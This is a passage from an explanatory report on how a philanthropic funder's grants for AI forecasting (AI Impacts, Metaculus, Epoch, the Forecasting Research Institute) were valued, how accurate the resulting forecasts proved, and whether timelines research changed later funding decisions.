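Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest to find new considerations that "could influence" its views on AI timelines and risk. It also hoped that people who had started work for the Future Fund's contest would publish it. The contest received 135 entries, and Open Philanthropy set aside $225,000 for six winners. FRI's $75,000 prize was in addition to that sum. Open Philanthropy did not promise a payment for changing a probability by a set amount.

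When Open Philanthropy announced the winners, it cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. An essay could win for stating a view clearly even if the judges disagreed with it. That is a sensible way to encourage debate, but it makes the prizes poor evidence of changed beliefs. The prize amounts are even weaker evidence of the essays' value, because the funder set the total before anyone had submitted an essay.

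### Outside valuations of AI Impacts and other grants

The most direct outside attempt to value a grant to AI Impacts is Sempere (2022), *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Sempere asked six researchers to estimate how much good each of nine grants, including the one to AI Impacts, had done compared with the others, counting only benefits that would not have occurred without the grant. The experiment was a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which develops Squiggle.

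Each researcher spent two to three hours on the task. They first compared grants in pairs, then made a second set of estimates by comparing each grant with a reference grant in its category. After seeing both sets, they gave a best guess. They then discussed the grants for an hour and divided about 100 points among the grants according to value. Not everyone completed every step.

The first two methods often gave contradictory answers. Five researchers used both on all nine grants, and in 19 of those 45 cases the two ranges did not overlap, even though each was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. For AI Impacts, two of the five researchers had ranges that did not overlap. The final estimates were much closer to each other, which Sempere treats as weak evidence of accuracy, because the discussion could have spread either knowledge or groupthink.

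Many of the researchers assigned most of the total value to a single grant. Before the discussion, one assigned 71% to Oxford research on the politics of AI, 21% to scholarships for two students, and less than 8% to AI Impacts and six other grants combined.

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch, who also took part, was more positive about AI Impacts. In the paired comparisons, Sevilla rated the $100,000 grant to AI Impacts 50 to 200 times as valuable as $525,000 for Ought, an AI research organisation, partly because AI Impacts had been more useful for Sevilla's research. Sevilla rated a class of AI fellows 10 to 20 times as valuable as the AI Impacts grant, but the fellowships cost about 11 times as much, so the two were roughly equal in value per dollar.

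Sevilla's figures for the Oxford grant show how unreliable such estimates are. Sevilla rated it 20 to 100 times as valuable as the AI Impacts grant and 20 to 50 times as valuable as the fellowships. But multiplying the second range by the fellowships' advantage over AI Impacts makes the Oxford grant 200 to 1,000 times as valuable as the AI Impacts grant. Oxford ranks above AI Impacts either way, but the two estimates of the gap differ by roughly a factor of ten. Sevilla was also not a detached judge, because Open Philanthropy had given Epoch almost $2 million three months before Sempere published the results.

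The whole exercise took an estimated 20 to 40 hours, or roughly three to five hours per grant, so a funder could have time for rough valuations of all its forecasting grants. For important decisions, Sempere recommends a more detailed model of how the grant is supposed to reduce risk. In an example for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Oxford research, Sempere multiplied a 12% chance of AGI before 2030 by a 30% chance that it would be built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would then build it, and a five-point improvement in the chance of a good outcome.

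Those figures give a 0.16 percentage point reduction in existential risk, although Sempere reported 0.081, apparently after halving the result by mistake. Replacing the single figures with ranges raised the estimate to 0.52 percentage points. A written model at least lets readers find errors and challenge the doubtful five-point figure. A similar model for AI Impacts would need to include how likely its readers were to change a decision, which is the hardest part to estimate.

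An earlier review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), covered 23 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Sempere searched online for each grantee's results and compared them with the grantee's goals. Eleven grants did as well as expected or better, and six did worse. There was too little public information to judge the other six, which had received 36% of the money. Sempere first took this lack of information as a sign of failure, but later found that some of these grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

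The published review contains no verdict on AI Impacts. Sempere shared the individual assessments with some of the fund's managers and published only two, on a maker of AI safety videos and a community centre in Moscow. The April 2019 round included the Metaculus grant, so one of the unpublished assessments may cover it. Sempere kept the rest private because a quick and possibly mistaken public judgement could hurt the people concerned. This is a good reason to protect individuals, but a weaker one to protect organisations that have received millions of dollars.

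### Citations and confidential case studies

Without estimates of value, funders and grantees rely on other signs of influence. Citation counts are easy to collect and hard to fake, but a cited work may not have influenced the belief it supports. For example, when explaining the 20% estimate for AGI by 2043, Beckstead cited a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith only as the best reference for a long-held view that computers would eventually do what brains do. Beckstead introduced a report by Tom Davidson in much the same way. The announcement by Beckstead and colleagues would add two to a count of citations by an important funder, though Beckstead already held both views.

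A better measure would separate passing mentions from cases where a finding influenced a decision. An evaluator could ask a sample of people who cited Epoch or FRI what they would have done without the research, and whether another source would have served as well. Their answers might be inaccurate, but they would address whether the research made a difference.

Confidential case studies can contain this kind of detail. But FRI chooses which cases to show its funders and has an interest in picking successes. A list of important decisions, drawn up before their outcomes were known, would also show how often officials ignored the forecasts. The funder could hire a reviewer to read the evidence in confidence and publish only a rating.

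Secrecy is less of an obstacle when the funder is also the client. Rosenberg says FRI has completed research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to inform its own grants. Coefficient Giving knows whether that research changed a grant and wouldn't need permission from a government or an AI company to describe what happened.

### No published review of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a review of the Forecasting Fund's results when it closed the fund in 2026. It is keeping the fund's web page online until the end of the year as a record of its work.

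Nine years earlier, the funder had published a review of its $1,186,000 contribution to a Future of Life Institute call for AI safety research (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The review covered what the funder's involvement had achieved, which projects it was responsible for funding, and what it had learned. The Forecasting Fund's grants total more than 40 times that contribution. A similar review of those grants could identify which forecasts grantmakers used and which they ignored. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether Coefficient Giving closed the fund because the work was disappointing, because other grants looked better, or for some reason unrelated to the value of forecasting.

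## How accurate the forecasts have been

Outsiders can check many of the forecasts that these grants paid for, because the dates have passed, but they cannot see how Coefficient Giving valued the grants. Most forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue were too low, while forecasts of some other things, such as computing hardware and public concern about AI, were too high. Forecasts about the end of the century cannot be scored yet.

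### Questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019

Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for forecasters. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto found no bias across the set, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI did better on benchmarks than forecasters expected, while computing hardware and the number of research papers grew less than they expected. Some of the hardware questions had little bearing on AI because they concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations.

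The forecasts were only a little better than chance. Metaculus gives a score of zero to someone who spreads probability evenly over the possible answers. Their average score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. In a smaller set of questions from around the same time, a group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77. That may mean choosing forecasters carefully improves accuracy, but only 11 of those questions were numerical, and they may have been easier.

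### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, so it ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

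The two groups disagreed widely about the risks by 2100, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. The table gives their median estimates. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and the experts in the AI rows are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
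| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Three years later, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

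| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results all had much the same cause, a rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four. Treated that way, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, they would favour it by about 65 to 1.

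Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more than the superforecasters. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

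Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, or extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. For a funder, this is one reason to support AI trend research, which supplies the data needed to extend trends.

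### Why short-term accuracy did not settle the argument about risk

FRI had hoped to learn whether more accurate short-term forecasters were more or less worried about the long term, but it found no link. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of each long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The participants differed too little in skill to show much about whether accuracy is related to beliefs about risk. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations. Most of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with how AI might kill people. Someone can correctly predict an Olympiad medal and still be wrong about whether companies will keep control of much stronger systems. The result therefore doesn't show that either side is right about the risk. The superforecasters' low estimates lose some support because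 they expected slower progress, but the experts' higher estimates also depend on a judgement about danger that no benchmark tests.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%. The results will show whether accuracy over five to eight years is a better guide to beliefs about long-term risk, but a funder choosing between the two views will have to decide before then.

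### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016, so its surveys show how opinion has changed. Its main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander recounts that Katja Grace began by emailing leading researchers, and 352 replied.

| Round | Replies | Response rate | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
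|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

The date researchers forecast hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that the questions were almost identical to the earlier ones, so new wording cannot explain the change. Some of it could be due to who answered, since AI Impacts contacted many more people in 2023 and about 85% of them did not reply. But the simplest explanation is that researchers had seen ChatGPT, which was released between the two surveys.

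The wording of AI Impacts' questions affects the answers more than the year in which they are asked. In 2023, the 50% date was 2047 when respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every task, but 2116 when they were asked about every occupation. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for occupations should have been no later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Funders who quote only the 2047 date may not know that the same survey also produced a date 69 years later.

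Analysts also use some judgement to produce a single date. Each respondent gives only three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and 50% by another. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst must fit a curve through those points and then combine thousands of curves, and that there are several reasonable ways to do both.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Their median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the survey results "should be out soon", in reply to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher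 Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. The file now on AI Impacts' website has a September 2026 date in its address. If the results first appeared then, the forecast was already out of date when it was published.

The dates that respondents gave have been a poor guide to when particular things will happen, but the surveys are still useful as evidence of what researchers believe. In 2023 the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5%, which showed that the worry was common among people who build AI.

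### FRI's expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was meant to avoid some of these problems by asking the same people every month and using questions whose answers will be known soon. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for three years. The panel began in mid-2025, and its forecasts on the hardest technical tasks have already turned out too low.

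*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year at a constant rate, and AI did so in little over a year. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter at most 30%.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. The miss is a little less dramatic than it looks because, as a commenter pointed out, the section had only 15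 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, but none had solved more than one.

The same thing happened the following spring. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In April and May 2026, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert surveyed predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

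The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2030. From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate doubled a little less than twice a year. If the length at 80% grows at the same pace, it will reach eight hours early in 2027, so the experts' forecast would require a sharp slowdown. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which is closer to the trend.

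The superforecasters are no longer clearly the more sceptical group. FRI asked both groups about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. Both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree it existed before 2100. If it does arrive, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. When the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive is included, the experts' forecast reaches a 50% chance of AGI in the later 2050s.

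When FRI launched the panel in November 2025, it wrongly presented 23% as the experts' probability that AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030. It had asked them what share of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of the world. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to choose rapid. Readers noticed the error, and FRI corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

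Many of the panel's forecasts cannot be checked for decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of over 10% of humanity within five years. Separate estimates for each scenario are more useful to a funder than a single figure, because the funder can watch which scenario is developing and change the estimate.

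Even near-term questions can leave out important events. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

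### Biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's most worrying miss was in biology. Its July 2025 study, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect a model to do this before 2030. Testing then showed that OpenAI's o3, which was already on sale, had done it by April 2025.

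Nobody has checked the fivefold increase, and it could be far too high or too low. A score on a written test also doesn't prove that a model could help somebody make a virus. But the experts had said in advance which result would worry them, and it came at least five years before most of them expected it. They also estimated that safeguards on AI models and on DNA synthesis could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

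Forecasters in a public survey about 2025 made the same mistake. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during the year, which it did.

### The yearly public surveys

That survey drew 421 people, mostly through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, far sooner than AI researchers in general expect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the year-end results.

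| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
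| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, with two forecasts nearly exact, two too low and one too high. They had some help on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench, because OpenAI announced much higher scores for o3 around the time the survey opened. Their revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, partly because the starting figure was out of date. The real rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

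People who expected human-level machines before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. As in FRI's tournament, a year of results did not show whose long-term view was right.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* opened a second survey, with new questions on how much AI speeds up the work of AI developers. It can't be fully scored until the year ends, but Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the first survey, for 2025, has been checking her own forecasts for 2026. At the start of the year, she predicted that by December a model would complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. This was above the long-term trend, which pointed to a little under 20 hours. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which returns to her forecasts in August, shows that this one already looked too low by March.

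### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared many of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. AI company leaders were the only large group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months.

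The superforecasters on FRI's panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The companies had reached $100 billion by July. Some of these figures depend on accounting. Axios reported in October that OpenAI's rate was $20 billion lower than the widely quoted $70 billion if sales through partners were not counted in full. The forecast was too low even with that adjustment, because Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year by September. Even *AI 2027* predicted a rate of only $38 billion for the largest AI company that month.

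Todd also joined the panel and expected faster progress than most of its members. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that kind of progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy".

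Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and he had a stake in the result because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. His selection does include results that point the other way. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts he examined, yet events have moved only 70–90% as fast as it described.

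Todd blames two errors for most of the misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that adds two points each time will be far too low. Todd corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, and the forecasts then improved.

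### Epoch's trend lines

Epoch AI mostly publishes trends, which stay accurate as long as their causes continue. Its best-known trend has held up well. In 2022 it estimated that the training compute of notable AI models had been doubling about every six months since 2010, or growing fourfold a year. Two years later it put the growth at four to five times a year. It also judged that training runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. It is too early to check that projection.

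The trend did not hold for every company. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier. OpenAI had found that extra training on a smaller model helped more than building a bigger one. Someone measuring progress by training compute alone would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had gone backwards.

Epoch also revised a forecast about training data. In 2022 it warned that AI developers could use up the stock of high-quality text by 2026. In 2024 it changed the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because filtered web pages had proved to be good training data and models could learn from the same text several times. Epoch had first assumed that training methods would stay the same, but developers changed them when text became scarce.

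The clearest break from trend was in AI capabilities. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the best score on it began rising almost twice as fast in spring 2024. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low ever since. Epoch later estimated the rise at about 14 points a year, and Cotra's forecast of 169 for the end of 2026 was close to that pace. The record reached 174 in November, which puts Cotra's forecast roughly four months behind.

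Epoch found the break in past data, as trend research usually does. Such research can't predict when the next break will come, but it can detect one within a year or so. Opinion surveys may take longer to reflect a break, as the researchers' unchanged forecast dates between 2016 and 2022 suggest.

### Correcting for a known error

Forecasts that are always wrong in the same direction can still be useful. If a panel's revenue forecasts are repeatedly half the true figure, a funder can double the next one. A funder could likewise treat the panel's date for a new AI ability as too late and plan for an earlier one.

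The correction has to be specific, though, because moving every forecast towards faster change would have worsened the forecasts of supercomputers, research papers, public concern and carbon capture. Assuming that an error will last is also risky. A July 2021 review of 64 resolved Metaculus questions, which Prieto cites, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters overestimated AI progress. A funder that adjusted for this would have moved its estimates in the wrong direction a year before ChatGPT was released.

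A forecast that puts a development too far in the future can lead a funder to spend too slowly, and later spending may not make up for the delay. In Cook and Corlouer's spending model, a donor who expects AGI around 2040 spends more slowly than one who expects it around 2030. If the earlier date is right, the donor who expected the later one can speed up after noticing the mistake, but by then it is too late to train researchers who should have started five years before. A biosecurity funder would face the same problem if it had scheduled its safeguards work on the assumption that AI would not match expert virologists until the 2030s.

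Funders can limit the harm from inaccurate forecasts by paying for quick scoring and for short-term questions alongside the long-term ones. Within weeks, the panel's coding forecast for 2030 looked likely to be wrong, which was early enough for a funder to change its plans. FRI did not publish its scores for the 2022 tournament until September 2025, a little over two years after it released the superforecasters' low expectations of AI.

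## Whether the research changed later funding

An accurate forecast may have no effect on funding if the funder would have made the same grants without it, while a mistaken one may redirect a great deal of money. The case that research influenced a funder is convincing only if the funder cited it when explaining a decision, funding changed afterwards, and nothing else explains the change equally well. The last condition is the hardest to meet because anyone could try ChatGPT and its successors from late 2022, and a funder who had never read a forecast would probably have started spending more on AI.

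Open Philanthropy also employed several people to study AI timelines. Their influence on their colleagues isn't evidence that grants to AI Impacts, Metaculus, Epoch or FRI had any influence.

### The 2016 decision to prioritise AI

Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered that estimate moderately robust, and was highly confident that even the most thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He wrote that without this view, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

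Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* treated a danger that might be 20 years away as urgent, because philanthropy often takes decades to produce results. The forecast also weakened his earlier objection that early safety research would be useless because AI methods would change too much before transformative AI arrived. Senior staff first shifted their time, which was scarcer than money, to the problem. Large grants followed, including $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

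Surveys and trend lines contributed little to Karnofsky's 10% estimate. In the survey he thought most useful, researchers had named the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034, but he suspected most people had answered without much thought. Others had estimated when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a brain. That might already have happened, and processing power was a poor guide to what AI could do.

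Karnofsky gave more weight to long conversations with three friends who worked in AI: Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. They and three other researchers listed the field's main unsolved problems. The list was not obviously long, none of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error, and the group's estimates suggested a chance of at least 10%.

The surveys still had some value as a check, because Karnofsky would have thought about the issue quite differently if their 10% date had been much later.

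Karnofsky's forecast is the clearest case of a forecast changing what Open Philanthropy did, because he stated both the probability and the priority that depended on it. Recent progress in AI also contributed, and he cited AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol two months earlier. The decision is a good argument for forecasting before acting, but it isn't evidence for paying outside organisations to do it, because the forecast took little beyond staff time and Open Philanthropy didn't make its first grant to AI Impacts until that December.

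*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quotes Alexander Berger, the funder's current chief executive, giving the same reason for its early interest in AI: it was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". If a low probability was enough to interest the funder, a more precise estimate may not have changed its later funding much.

### How the biological anchors report worked

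By 2020 Open Philanthropy had a far more detailed forecast, a draft of over 200 pages by Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, then reduced that requirement each year to allow for better algorithms. In her model, transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year t when

budget(t) ÷ price of computation(t) ≥ requirement in 2020 ÷ algorithmic improvement(t)

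Budgets grow and prices fall, so the left side rises while the right side shrinks.

The requirement is the hardest number to estimate. Cotra used six comparisons with biology and gave each a wide range. The table shows the middle of each range, taken from a commenter's quotation of Cotra in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 forum discussion. "Feedback" means how long a model has to act before it gets a signal of whether it did well.

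| Comparison | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Time for better algorithms to halve this |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human brain from birth to adulthood | 10^28 | 3.5 years |
| Brain-sized model, quick feedback | 10^31 | 3 years |
| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years |
| Brain-sized model, medium feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years |
| Brain-sized model, slow feedback | 10^38 | 2 years |
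| Computation in all animal brains over evolution | 10^41 | 2 years |

The largest of the six figures is ten trillion times the smallest, so the final date depends heavily on how much weight each comparison gets. Cotra spread 90% of the probability across the six comparisons and, as Epoch AI explains, kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a median around 2050. In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040.

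### Whether mistaken timelines controlled the money

People who know the field well have claimed that forecasting and AI trend research had a large effect on funding. Commenting on the launch of the forecasting programme in 2024, Oliver Habryka guessed that no other research had done more to change where altruists gave their money in the previous few years. He gave no figures, and he was describing a whole community of donors rather than one funder.

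Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that Open Philanthropy's AI timelines were too long, its estimates of the danger were too low, and these beliefs were "in control of funding". His examples were Cotra's median timeline and a report in which Joe Carlsmith, another employee, put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalls staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on views like these.

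Habryka and Yudkowsky could both be right, because timelines research may have moved a lot of money in the wrong direction. Proving that the research influenced funding would therefore not show that it was worth funding.

Several people replied that the long median timeline did not determine grants. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, estimates that most of the funder's AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky describes. He cites Karnofsky's 2016 essay, in which Karnofsky based the priority on a 10% chance that AI would arrive early. Shlegeris isn't neutral, since Redwood has received large grants from the funder, but the essay is public and supports him.

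Another safety researcher accepts Yudkowsky's account of what the funder believed around 2020, a median timeline of roughly 30 years and a 10% chance of disaster, but doubts that these beliefs affected technical grants much, because people usually prefer to prepare for AI arriving early, when they can make more difference. Published timelines may also differ from what people privately believed. One commenter recalls a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the funder took short timelines seriously but feared that saying so would attract others to AI without persuading them of the risk.

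Karnofsky oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022. In late 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He now thinks it more likely than not by about 2031, and accepts that his earlier forecasts may count as bad. But he argues that people can make good decisions without good forecasts, as a trader has to know whether to buy a stock and how to hedge it, but not every price it might reach. He says he spent a lot of time on what the funder should do if transformative AI were only ten, five or three years away. He also thinks that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants, because many of them wanted less policy work and faster spending for its own sake.

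Yudkowsky also makes the charge against effective altruists in Oxford, but the evidence about their beliefs is against him. In reply, the philosopher Toby Ord reports that eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute plotted their AGI forecasts in 2017, and the middle of their median dates was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalls that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had timelines of 10 to 20 years. But Ord's figures don't show whose beliefs controlled the money, which is what Yudkowsky asked.

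It is also too early to call Cotra's 2050 median wrong by her own definition, which was AI that would make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, still expects that around 2045. But Cotra dropped the 2050 date within two years, and AI progress since then has made it look late.

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky endorsed Cotra's method as the best available for making a best guess, and Alexander expected her report to affect "millions of dollars in funding". But neither Yudkowsky nor the people who answered him name a grant that the report caused or prevented. The report could hardly have changed the decision to prioritise AI, because that decision required a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and Cotra estimated a 10% chance by 2031.

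The report is more likely to have affected how fast the funder spent. In Cook and Corlouer's model, later forecast dates for advanced AI call for slower spending, so a funder guided by Cotra's median could have had the right priority and still spent too slowly. In defence of the slower pace, Berger recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the field at first lacked people and a clear strategy. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. The same reasoning presumably applied in 2020.

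Cotra's influence on other forecasters is easier to trace. Daniel Kokotajlo replaced the inputs in her spreadsheet with ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. He regards his later work on short timelines as building on hers, although another commenter has trouble seeing the connection.

### In-house research and outside grants

Cotra, Carlsmith and Tom Davidson were Open Philanthropy employees when they wrote their reports. Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* lists their work, with a warning that the funder has no institutional view on AI. The reports used outside research mostly for inputs, and Open Philanthropy had not necessarily paid for that research. Cotra based her estimate of the rate of algorithmic improvement mainly on a 2020 study by two OpenAI researchers, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed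 to match a 2012 image-recognition model had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She did not examine a 2013 review by Katja Grace in detail, partly because Grace, who later led AI Impacts, had written most of it before the deep learning boom.

All three employees left in 2025. In his letter, Berger says he is glad that outside groups now do this kind of work, but he sees a growing need for staff who can turn it into plans for grants. He notes that a good theoretical paper on using AI for safety research is still far from a funding plan. When the funder pays for research at Epoch or FRI, someone on its staff still has to work out which grants the findings should change. Coefficient Giving may therefore rebuild an internal research team.

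### FRI's tournament and the call for benchmarks

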